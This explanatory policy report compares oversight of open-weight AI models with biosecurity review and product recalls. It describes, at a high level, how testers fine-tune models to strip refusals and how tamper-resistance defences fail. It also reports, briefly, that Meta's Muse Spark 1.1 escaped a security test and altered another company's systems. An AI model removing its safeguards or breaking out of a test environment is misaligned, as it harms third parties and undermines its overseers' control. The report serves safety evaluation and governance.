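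SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules find the wording vague. Huxiu quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long called for stricter oversight, as saying the policy could prove too loose or too strict. This vagueness is a drawback of giving up the old lists, which missed new dangers but let researchers look up whether a particular bacterium was covered.

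The policy also leaves two large gaps. It cannot ban privately funded research, because that would take an act of Congress. It also does not prohibit purely computational work, even when researchers use software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of agencies will monitor such work instead. A university could therefore use a federal grant to train a model that designs viruses, then publish its weights without going to the board. The policy would apply once somebody proposed to make one of the viruses in a laboratory.

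### How often review changes a paper

The few good figures available suggest that review rarely changes what scientists publish. For *Dual-Use Review Policies of Biomedical Research Journals* (2011), David Resnik and colleagues surveyed biomedical journals. Of the 155 that replied, about 8 per cent had a written policy on dual-use research, and about 6 per cent had reviewed any such research in the previous five years. The survey predates the flu dispute, so more journals may have policies now.

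Federal review has also been rare. The health department panel set up under the 2017 guidance reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them, according to Reason (2025), a magazine generally sceptical of government. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* treats the H5N1 papers as exceptional. Even those were both published with their methods and data after months of argument.

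These numbers could mean that little research is dangerous enough to change, or that reviewers miss dangerous work. They leave out researchers who drop an idea or tone down a paper because they expect trouble. The panel's short list of cases also suggests that officials sent it very few projects. If a rule for AI let developers decide whether their own models needed review, reviewers could receive just as few cases.

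### Grading biological data by risk

In 2012 the board had no way to share the sensitive parts of a paper with only some people. The Microsoft-led team had a way to do this in 2025, when it published its study of how AI-redesigned toxins could get past DNA screening. The team gave its riskiest data and code to IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, which sorts the material into tiers. Applicants say who they are and what they want the material for, and reviewers decide whether to grant access. *Science* accepted this arrangement in place of full publication. IBBIS can also release material later if it stops being dangerous, which would have suited the botulinum sequence.

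*Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026, proposed a general system for grading new biological data. Its five Biosecurity Data Levels are modeled on laboratory safety levels. Most data would stay open. Users would need approval to access the small part that could teach an AI model what makes a virus spread or kill. At the highest levels, they would also have to work inside a secure computing system instead of downloading files.

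The proposal would take effect early enough to matter for open weights, because developers cannot train a model on data they don't have. It is much less useful for the large amount of virus data already in public databases, and it depends on laboratories in many countries grading their data in similar ways.

### Deciding early when nobody needs a grant

Early review works in biology when somebody with power over a project hears about it before it starts. This condition partly holds for the largest open-weight models, because few companies can train a model like Kimi K3 and they plan the computing long in advance. It does not hold for the many people who fine-tune such a model afterwards.

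Results are hard to predict in both fields. Fouchier's group was surprised that its virus became able to spread through the air, and developers often cannot tell what a model will do until they have trained it. But biologists have to decide early because a dangerous virus can escape as soon as it exists. A trained model on a well-protected server does not spread by accident, so its developer can test the finished weights and then decide. Review before training would still help by setting the conditions for release before the company has spent money and wants a return.

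The second half of the condition is harder to meet. American reviewers have leverage because universities need federal grants. Under the 2026 policy, an institution that takes any federal money for life sciences must also check its privately funded work in the field and report risky projects every year. Moonshot and Alibaba receive no such grants, so reviewers would not have this leverage over them.

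Governments have some substitutes at home. They can put conditions on the computing time they give to university groups and small companies, or buy AI only from developers that accept review. Export law may add some pressure. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (2025) that if a public model gives controlled biological information to a foreign citizen, its developer or the company running it could be responsible for an illegal export. That risk should push companies that host models to test them carefully. The threat is weaker against a developer that has published its weights, because users then produce the information on private machines.

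If a private developer wants none of these benefits, only a law that binds everyone can require it to submit to review, as grant conditions do in biology. For a foreign developer, that law must come from its own country or make access to a valuable market depend on review. China's export registration gives its Commerce Ministry an early look at Chinese releases, but the ministry is concerned with technology leaving China, not with preventing epidemics.

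Another approach is to control something every would-be attacker needs, rather than restrict the developer. In June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other technology leaders and scientists asked Congress to require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders and keep records. Such a law would apply whichever model a customer had used, including a foreign one with its safeguards removed. It would also have covered a private project like the horsepox synthesis if the supplier had been American, but buyers could still order from sellers in other countries.

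### Who reviews, and who has to listen

An independent reviewer needs the expertise to judge the work and access to details the public cannot see. Both are available for AI. The British and American government institutes that tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot posted its weights had no stake in the model's success. They could also run experiments on the model, whereas a biology panel usually has to rely on a written description.

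Their findings did not bind Moonshot. The 2012 advisory board had no formal power either, but *Science*, *Nature* and the government agency that had paid for the research cared about its opinion. For open weights, the nearest equivalent to a journal is a repository such as Hugging Face, which could refuse to host a model that reviewers considered too dangerous. But a developer gains much less from a particular repository than a young scientist does from a paper in *Nature*, and can easily upload the weights elsewhere.

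Reviews may also take too long. The new American biology board has 90 days for an ordinary review, whereas Moonshot posted K3's weights eleven days after it opened the model as a hosted service. Export rules can slow reviewers further. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that many leading biosecurity experts working for American AI companies are foreign citizens, and that discussing a model's most dangerous answers with them can require a licence. A licence can take a month or more, while the companies want to finish testing within weeks. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for general permission to do such tests. Bloomfield and colleagues favour a narrow exemption for approved organisations, which seems sensible because the present rules make it harder to find out what a model can do before its release.

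### What would redaction mean for weights?

An editor can redact a paper by deleting a paragraph or a table, and the rest still makes sense. This worked for the botulinum sequence because the dangerous part was small, separate and impossible to guess. But a model's knowledge of virology is spread over a vast number of weights that it also uses for medicine and chemistry, so deleting a block of them might damage its useful skills and leave much of the dangerous knowledge in place.

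Developers can try to get an effect similar to redaction by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or by training a finished model to lose a skill. But while someone who reads a redacted paper has to recover the missing details by research, someone with the weights can try to restore the skill by fine-tuning on other people's papers. If those papers are public, the developer has only made the skill less convenient to get. Both methods are more promising when the missing data is also hard to get, which is a good reason to combine them with graded access to the most dangerous data.

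A developer could also redact the whole weight file and publish only its methods and test results. Readers would still learn that such a model is possible and roughly how to build it. In Bostrom's terms, the developer would have withheld the data but released the idea, which may be all a well-funded competitor needs.

### Sharing weights with a few people

Controlled access to biological data works when few people have a legitimate need for the data, someone can refuse access to everyone else, and recipients do not pass the data on. An AI developer can arrange the first two conditions for model weights but has less control over the third. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models only to researchers who applied. Within about a week, someone had posted the files on a public forum, and Meta could not get them back.

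The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each recipient has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5 per cent with 50 recipients and 63 per cent with 1,000. Limited sharing is therefore realistic for a specialised biological model that a few dozen laboratories need, but much less so for a general-purpose model with thousands of serious users.

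The proposal for Biosecurity Data Levels avoids this problem at its highest levels by keeping the files in one place and letting approved people work on them there. Researchers could study model weights in the same way, fine-tuning a model or examining its internal workings without taking away a copy. The developer could still exclude a user or shut the system down. This arrangement would not help a hospital that wants to run the model on its own machines, because the weights would not be open.

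## Testing open weights before release

While a developer holds the only copies of its weights, it can test them before deciding whether to publish. Most safety tests are a poor guide to that decision because they are run on the model as the developer would release it. After release, users can remove the model's safeguards, train it to do new things and connect it to tools the developer never tried. Reviewers therefore have to assess the most dangerous model that somebody could plausibly make from the weights.

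### What a worst-case evaluation measures

In ordinary safety testing, a developer sends the finished model harmful requests and counts the refusals. This count is useful for a hosted model, since its users can't easily change it. But it doesn't measure how much an open-weight model could help with those requests if it stopped refusing.

In a worst-case evaluation, testers alter the model as a capable attacker would, then measure how well it performs dangerous tasks. They have to specify the attacker's budget, because someone with unlimited money could train a new model from scratch and would not need the published weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls this kind of testing crucial for open releases. Outside auditors need full access to the model to do it, because they cannot learn what an altered version would do just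 by questioning the original.

A marginal-risk assessment compares a model's test result with what people can already get. Suppose an altered model completes 60 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks. The release adds a great deal if the best available open model completes 20 per cent, but little if it completes 58 per cent. A regulator who considers anything above 50 per cent unacceptable would object in both cases. The comparison is fair only if testers alter the existing model too. If its score then rises from 58 to 70 per cent, the new release adds nothing on this measure.

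### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible before release. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good equipment, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

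The researchers used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. After this training, it refused almost none of them and had lost little of its general ability. They then trained one version on biology tasks, using a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles. OpenAI did not release either version.

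They compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
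| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Solving problems with unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
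| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both failed completely without hints | Not compared |

The extra training improved the model's results much more in biology than in hacking. Much of the biology gain came from removing refusals and from browsing, but the original model had never refused the hacking tests, and browsing seldom helped with them. The model failed those tests mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them.

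These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, along with its analysis of likely threats and available safeguards. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological risk but would not significantly advance what models could do. They altered only gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated the other open models and overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they may also have underestimated gpt-oss itself, because they had limited training data and simple tools and did not restore the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out earlier.

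The safety margin in biology may also have been narrow. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The altered gpt-oss performed roughly as well as o3 on the SecureBio tests. Wallace and colleagues warned against looking only at marginal risk.

OpenAI evaluated its own product, although SecureBio helped with some of the tests and other outsiders commented on the work. But OpenAI published enough detail for critics to identify the weak points, which few other open-weight developers have done.

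### What later releases reported

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, as of October. Only OpenAI reported testing how others might tamper with its model. Six reports mentioned choosing training data for safety, some in no more than three sentences, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Developers may do more than they report, and most of these models came out before OpenAI's study.

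The practice has not become standard since. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given. An attacker would not have needed to remove any refusals for those tasks, though further training might still have improved the model's skills.

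British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 before its release. A reviewer of K3.1 Pro would also have to find out how much it costs to restore the exploit-writing ability that Moonshot weakened.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can try to reduce the worst harm a model could enable by building protection into the weights, where users can't easily switch it off. One way is to keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

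In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and the same design. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, such as "pathogen". The strictest filter discarded everything flagged, about 8 per cent of the main training documents. A milder version used a small language model to check flagged documents in the last phase of training and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

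The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology related to, but less sensitive than, the knowledge needed for a weapon. Someone could score 46 per cent on the public version by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25 per cent by guessing at random, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models knew much less of the sensitive biology than the unfiltered one but did about as well on other subjects.

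The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, or small adjustments to the weights, on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. Earlier protections had failed within several hundred steps at most. Training on unrelated text, as an ordinary company might do, did not restore the knowledge either.

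Filtering does not stop a model from using a fact it never learned if somebody supplies a document containing it. Adding a second protection after training helped, but no combination of protections held when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could also read it without a model. That is reassuring for simple facts, but less so if a model can combine many papers and help with the work.

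The researchers' 10,000 training steps took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips, so the computing required would hardly stop a serious attacker. Collecting suitable training material might be harder, since the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Their models were about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the researchers tested the models' knowledge rather than their ability to give practical help in a laboratory.

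OpenAI had less success with filtering. It filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half, but the model did about as well in biology as a comparable OpenAI model without the same cuts. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the details of filtering matter. Halving a dataset may leave enough for the model to learn from.

In 2026, filtering still looks most promising when it covers a whole field of science, as in the protein models that British government researchers have since tested. Casper and colleagues report that it works less well for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies, such as willingness to comply with harmful requests. It is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. In computer security, attack and defence require so much of the same knowledge that filtering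 might also remove the skills that make a model useful to defenders.

### Training a model to resist tampering

The other approach is to train the finished model so that later changes do not easily restore unwanted behaviour. For example, a developer can simulate an attacker's training and adjust the model to withstand it. This would be much cheaper than training a new model on filtered data, but it has worked poorly.

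*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine forms of tampering. Five of the models were versions of a Llama model to which other researchers had added defences. The study tried many settings for each attack, and counted an attack as successful only if the model also kept most of its general ability. No model kept its safeguards under every form of tampering, and the added defences largely failed.

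Inventors of defences often report that their methods withstand thousands of training steps, but Casper and colleagues found that the best had lasted only several hundred when other researchers attacked them. One likely reason is that inventors train a model against a narrow set of attacks and then test it on similar ones. The TamperBench results are consistent with *Deep Ignorance* because they mainly concern whether a model refuses requests, not whether it has the knowledge to answer them.

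A skilled user can remove a protection once and post the altered model for everyone else. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models modified to disable safeguards. Reviewers should therefore rely little on tamper-resistant training when deciding whether a dangerous model is safe to publish.

### What a reviewer still cannot measure

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, several of which affect how far a developer can rely on its test results. Most tampering tests use fine-tuning, but people can also compress a model, merge it with another or change its internal workings while it runs. A protection that withstands one kind of change may fail against another, and testing every combination would be impractical. Researchers don't yet know which few attacks would reveal most of the danger.

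Tests of safeguards also lack a common measure. One team may report how many examples it took to defeat a safeguard, while another reports training steps, computing power or human effort. A regulator could not easily tell which of two models was harder to misuse, even if both developers had tested honestly.

A record of careful filtering would not prove that a model lacks dangerous knowledge either, because the model might work it out from harmless material. Casper and colleagues also knew of no direct test of whether a large model that has not learned a field but can search the web is less useful in that field than one that has learned it. If search makes up most of the difference, filtering offers much less protection than tests of stored knowledge suggest.

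Reviewers can't test every model that people derive from a release, since users may upload thousands of new models to a repository in a day. When reviewers test the original weights, they therefore have to anticipate how users might modify them.

A developer could postpone some of these questions by giving users most of a model but keeping a few layers on its own server. Users would have to contact the server to run the model, so the developer could still observe them and cut them off. But this would slow the model down, and researchers do not know how easily attackers could reconstruct the missing layers of a large model.

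### Whose misuse should a test imitate?

OpenAI's testers described their imaginary attacker in some detail, but many developers do not. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve AI companies in April 2026. Magic, a small developer, described its attacker as a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Others used phrases such as "well-resourced" without defining them, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe an attacker at all. The companies with published policies mostly build closed models, while open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely not published comparable policies.

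Zhang's proposal, made public in August 2026, would have developers profile likely misusers before testing. Each profile covers six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment and other infrastructure, money, and time. Choosing the profile in advance, as medical researchers register a trial's design before seeing its results, would make it harder for developers to dismiss a bad result by saying that no real attacker would go to such lengths.

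These choices can greatly change a result. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt. An attacker who tries five times has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, while one who tries 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance. Wallace and colleagues noted that hundreds of attempts might be practical for somebody searching public code in private, but that needing so many would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

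Developers who test each attacker profile separately could miss attacks that combine them. An expert with a large budget can alter the weights and publish the result, which a novice can then use for free. A test for open weights should therefore include a novice using a model that an expert has altered.

### Who reviews open models today

Most review is still voluntary. Companies typically set capability thresholds in their safety policies and say what they will do if a model crosses one, such as restricting access or keeping the model private. Zhang notes that nobody knows whether companies would keep these promises under commercial pressure. Companies also usually choose the tests and interpret the results themselves, a weakness that the independent review boards in biology are meant to avoid.

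The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May to its existing partners, Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials had considered a 90-day review, but the June executive order set a maximum of 30 days. The order cannot be used to create a compulsory licence for new models, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*.

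The framework that officials showed to companies on 4 August left out open models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it did not clearly define which capabilities or security risks would trigger a review of a closed model. During a review, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs. The framework also said that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. That wording would still allow testing them before release.

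Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models in its testing once they reached the frontier. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the still-secret framework published. Officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

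*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that publishing a model's weights should not exempt the model from testing. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had escaped a badly configured security test and altered another company's systems, and Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy does not think the successor should be tested less rigorously just because people will be able to download it.

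A worst-case evaluation doesn't depend on an open model's safeguards, since the testers remove them first and measure what the model can do without them. Opponents say that testing the safeguards is pointless because bad actors will remove them, and this is a better reply to them than MacCarthy's, which is that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models.

Another objection is that the government could not enforce a ban on a model that failed testing. MacCarthy answers that officials could still act against American repositories and cloud companies. Even without a ban, a bad test result before release could persuade the developer to keep the weights private.

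Chinese developers pose a harder problem for any American scheme. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source saying that companies cooperate to keep the US government's favor, which China does not care about. MacCarthy would make review a condition of selling in the American market and seek an agreement with China on narrow risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. That condition could influence a company that sells hosted services in the United States, but officials would have little leverage over one that only gives its weights away.

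### Tools invented after release

The weights in a downloaded file stay the same, but people may learn to do more with them. Somebody may find a better way to train the model, connect it to new software, or use a stronger model to produce training data for it. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a small amount of training and more time to reason raised a model's performance significantly above what its developer had measured in tests. They add that such untapped abilities are poorly understood in open-weight models.

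Large gains are not inevitable. In the gpt-oss study, three further methods of improving the model's hacking results added at most four percentage points each, and letting several copies vote on biology questions did not help. But OpenAI tested only methods it knew about in 2025. David Krueger, a machine learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction.

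Reviewers can leave a safety margin for future improvements in tools. Suppose they consider a score of 70 dangerous, an altered model scores 60 today, and new tools raise the score of the same weights by 8 points a year. The model would reach 70 in 15 months. If defenders needed two years to prepare, the developer should not publish it yet, even though it passes today's test. However, nobody has a reliable estimate of the yearly increase, and one invention could add much more than 8 points at once.

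Newer open models may make this problem less important. A tool invented 15 months from now will probably be more useful with a newer open model than with an old one, so the old model may add little risk. But this holds only if other developers keep publishing stronger weights, which they should not do if the new tool makes those models dangerous too.

Anyone with the published weights can run a worst-case evaluation, so testers can repeat it whenever an important new tool appears. A bad result would come too late to prevent the model's release, but it could still lead hosting companies to stop offering the model and other developers to hold back similar ones.

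## Product recalls, warnings and liability

Makers of cars, toys and food also discover some dangers only after selling their products. Product safety law can then require a recall, and the EU's AI Act provides a similar power for some AI models. But recalls often miss a large share of the affected products, even when each is a physical object with a serial number. Lawmakers have therefore added other duties for dangerous products that stay in use, mainly to warn people and compensate anyone injured.

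### What counts as a recall

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), better known as the General Product Safety Regulation, covers most consumer goods other than food and medicines. It defines a recall as any measure aimed at getting back a product that consumers already have, and a withdrawal as any measure aimed at keeping a product in the supply chain from going on sale. For example, a toy company withdraws a doll when it asks shops to clear it from their shelves, and recalls the doll when it asks parents to bring it back. The request to parents is a recall even if no parent returns the doll, because the definition depends on the measure's aim.

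Corrective action is a broader term than withdrawal or recall. In the European Union's Market Surveillance Regulation (2019/1020), it covers anything a business does to end a breach of the rules, whether voluntarily or because an authority required it (European Union, 2024). Repairing a product, destroying stock and adding a warning label can all qualify. For AI, deleting a weight file from Hugging Face would be a withdrawal, and asking everyone who downloaded it to erase their copies would be a recall. Publishing a safer version would be a corrective action but not a withdrawal or a recall.

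In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) handles most household goods. It can order a recall after a formal hearing, but Williams (2018), in *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*, notes that companies carry out the vast majority voluntarily, after negotiating with the agency. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicles. In a vehicle recall, the owner usually keeps the car and gets a free repair.

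### The steps of a recall

Suppose a company learns that one of its electric heater models has caught fire in three homes. In the United States, it must tell the CPSC immediately if its information reasonably supports the conclusion that the heater has a dangerous defect, according to GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors. It may not wait for its engineers to prove the cause. A European company must alert the authorities through an online portal, the Safety Business Gateway.

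The company then looks for the buyers. Under the EU regulation, it must directly contact every affected consumer it can identify, for example through online orders or loyalty cards, and publish a notice for the rest. The notice may not use words that play down the danger, such as "voluntary" or "precautionary". Carmakers have better records because nearly every car has a registered owner. In the United States, they must mail each owner a letter within 60 days of reporting the defect to NHTSA, even if the spare parts aren't ready.

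The wording of a recall notice also affects whether people act on it. After the recall of Takata airbags, which could explode and spray metal into the car, many American owners who had received notices thought the airbag might just fail to inflate. An independent monitor found that people were more likely to act on words like "kill" and "explode" than on "defective".

When a product is recalled, EU consumers can usually choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund, at the company's expense. American carmakers normally offer only a repair.

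Finally, the authority measures the response. NHTSA divides the number of repaired vehicles by the number recalled, after subtracting those that have been scrapped, exported or stolen, or that the maker cannot reach for other legitimate reasons. If a company recalls 100,000 cars, repairs 60,000 and can show that 10,000 qualify for exclusion, its completion rate is 67 per cent instead of 60. The CPSC's measure, by contrast, can understate a recall's effect because it counts only people who took the company's remedy. As GAO points out, a parent who throws away a recalled toy from a fast-food meal has also removed the danger.

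Nobody could calculate either rate for open weights, because download counts include repeat downloads and omit copies passed between private computers.

### How many products come back

NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) reports an average completion rate of 65.8 per cent for vehicles recalled between 2012 and 2022. The agency's earlier *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) breaks down recalls by the age of the oldest vehicle involved, because carmakers do not report repairs for each model year. For household goods, Williams gives an overall completion rate of 65 per cent across 865 closed cases.

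| Recalled product | Completion rate | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| US vehicles, oldest up to 3 years old | 84.1% | Recalls from 2018 to 2022, by the fifth quarterly report |
| US vehicles, oldest 4 to 9 years old | 62.6% | The same |
| US vehicles, oldest 10 years or more | 34.2% | The same |
| US household goods | 65% | Cases from fiscal years 2014 to 2016, including stock held by makers and shops |
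| US meat and poultry | 29% (median) | Recalls from 1994 to 2015 in which the company recovered something |
| Samsung Galaxy Note 7, United States | 97% | One recall, in 2016 |
| Cars with Takata airbags, Australia | 99.9% | One series of recalls, completed by 2021 |

The figure for household goods overstates how well recalls work, because it includes stock in companies' own warehouses, which is easy to deal with. Consumers respond much less. The OECD reports response rates as low as 3 per cent in some countries. In a CPSC study of 32 recalls, about a quarter of the people thought to be using the product contacted the company.

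Older recalled cars are much less likely to be repaired, mainly because makers lose track of their owners. The dealer who services a new car knows who bought it, but later owners use cheaper garages. In one American trial, canvassers going door to door to find owners of recalled cars found that nearly half the registration details were wrong. Letters from state motor vehicle departments led to two or three times as many repairs as the makers' letters alone, partly because owners trusted the sender.

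Repair rates also tend to be lower when the remedy is delayed. NHTSA found that about 67 per cent of recalled vehicles were repaired when the remedy was available within 60 days, but only about 45 per cent when it took a year. Some of that difference may come from the Takata recalls, which involved old cars and a shortage of parts.

People often ignore recalls of cheaper goods even when they know about them. The European Commission's *Behavioural study on strategies to improve the effectiveness of product recalls* (2021) cites an earlier survey in which a third of consumers kept using a dangerous product after seeing a recall notice. In the study's own survey, 153 people explained why they had done nothing about a recall. A quarter said the product was cheap, 21 per cent that the process took too much time or effort, and 20 per cent that they saw no risk. People also overestimate how likely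 they are to respond to a recall. About 85 per cent said they would contact the company if they owned a recalled product, but only 50 per cent of those who had owned one had done so.

The two recalls that came close to 100 per cent used stronger measures than letters. Consumers International's *Rapid recall* describes how Samsung, whose phones sometimes caught fire, sent warnings to the phones and could ultimately stop them from working. Australia temporarily refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata airbags, so their owners could not legally drive them.

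An open-weight developer has no comparable way to make an old copy useless. If a model is too large for most users' own machines, cloud companies might act like the Australian registration offices and refuse to run a recalled version. But they would have to inspect what their customers run to enforce this, which a bank or hospital might not accept.

A partial recall also prevents less harm for weights than for cars. If the danger is spread evenly, repairing 66 out of 100 cars prevents about 66 per cent of the crashes the defect would cause. If 9,990 of 10,000 people with a dangerous model delete it, any of the remaining ten can still give copies to everyone else.

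Registration helps developers reach only the users who want to hear from them. A repository could ask for an email address before each download, as some already do, and use it to send safety notices. The notices would reach companies that build products on the model, but not people who give a false address or get the file from a friend. Car registration is harder to avoid because the police check number plates. A compulsory register would also deter some honest users who chose open weights for privacy.

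### Food that people have already eaten

A recall cannot retrieve food that people have already eaten. *Food recalls associated with foodborne disease outbreaks, United States, 2006–2016* (Qiu, Dewey-Mattia and colleagues, 2021) compared 226 outbreaks that involved recalls with others that did not. The United States records about 800 food-borne outbreaks a year, so only a small minority involve recalls. In 48 per cent of the outbreaks with a recall, the recall came after the outbreak had ended.

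Companies may recover more of a recalled food when it keeps for a long time and the seller knows who bought it. In 2017 a British retailer recalled frozen burgers that had made people ill. According to *Investigation into a national outbreak of STEC O157:H7*, the burgers could last at least a year in a freezer, the retailer contacted buyers directly, and about 19,000 of 30,252 units (63 per cent) were destroyed. This is only one case, and shelf life may matter less than it appears to here. *Assessment of Meat and Poultry Product Recalls Due to Salmonella Contamination* (2017) found that the share of product recovered in American recalls did not depend on the time between production and recall or on the complexity of the distribution chain.

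A food recall can still protect people who have eaten the food, because they learn which symptoms to watch for and can tell a doctor what they ate. AI users may need similar warnings about work a model has already done. If a developer discovers that its model often writes programs with a particular security flaw, replacing the model prevents new mistakes, but users also have to check the programs they are already running. The developer cannot identify those programs, so the warning needs to describe the flaw clearly enough for their owners to find them.

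### Cars repaired by remote update

Carmakers can now fix some defects by sending new software over the internet, so the owner doesn't have to visit a garage. About 40 per cent of owners in American surveys gave the inconvenience of such a visit as their main reason for ignoring a recall. Some newer cars also show recall notices on the dashboard and repeat them every seven days until the driver dismisses them.

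Remote repair should raise completion rates, but NHTSA's two reports give no separate figures for it. The agency treats recalls with remote updates as high-risk and watches them more closely. A high completion rate would not prove that an update worked. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and sent most of them a remote update. NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 after further crashes, noting that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

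Remote repair depends on a lasting connection between the maker and the product, which hosted models have but downloaded models lack. Some programs for running open models can fetch a newer version when the user asks, and developers could make these updates automatic for people who want them. Many businesses would still refuse, because a new version may behave differently and break a product they have already tested. Remote repair therefore passes the transfer test only for willing users whose software stays connected.

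### StarLink maize

Maize is a closer comparison with model weights than a car is, because maize can reproduce. StarLink, a genetically modified variety sold by Aventis CropScience, made its own insecticide, a protein called Cry9C. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved it only for animal feed, because nobody had ruled out the protein causing allergies. In September 2000, testers found StarLink DNA in taco shells.

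Farmers had planted StarLink on about 600,000 acres over three years, less than half a per cent of the maize area, according to *Molecular farming navigates a complex regulatory landscape*. But farmers and grain merchants stored and shipped it with ordinary maize. In a bulletin, CTAHR, the University of Hawaii's agricultural college, repeats an estimate that as much as half the 2000 harvest may have contained StarLink, but questions how so small a crop could have affected so much grain. One truckload can contaminate a whole silo, which is a likely explanation. Companies recalled hundreds of foods, and Aventis took StarLink off the market. *Transgene Biocontainment Strategies for Molecular Farming* puts the cost to Aventis at about $500 million.

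The clean-up worked well. The EPA (2008) estimated that a heavily exposed person could have eaten up to 57 micrograms of StarLink protein a day in 2000, but only 0.007 micrograms in 2006. That year, 99.99 per cent of more than 412 million bushels of maize tested negative, and the EPA concluded that StarLink had virtually disappeared from the food supply. It also reported no scientific evidence that StarLink had caused allergic reactions.

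StarLink disappeared for several reasons that do not apply to weights. Mills could detect the protein with a quick test, which they ran about four million times. American farmers usually buy new hybrid seed each year, so most of the supply ended once Aventis stopped selling StarLink. Each harvest also diluted what was left. Above all, almost nobody wanted to keep growing it, because buyers would reject the grain. A copied weight file does not get weaker, its holder does not need to buy a new one, and someone may keep it because the model can do something dangerous.

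A crop can reappear even after its developer decides not to sell it. *Crop Biotechnology and Product Stewardship* describes a herbicide-tolerant wheat that a company tested and then dropped. In 2013 it turned up on a farm in Oregon, and American wheat exports suffered.

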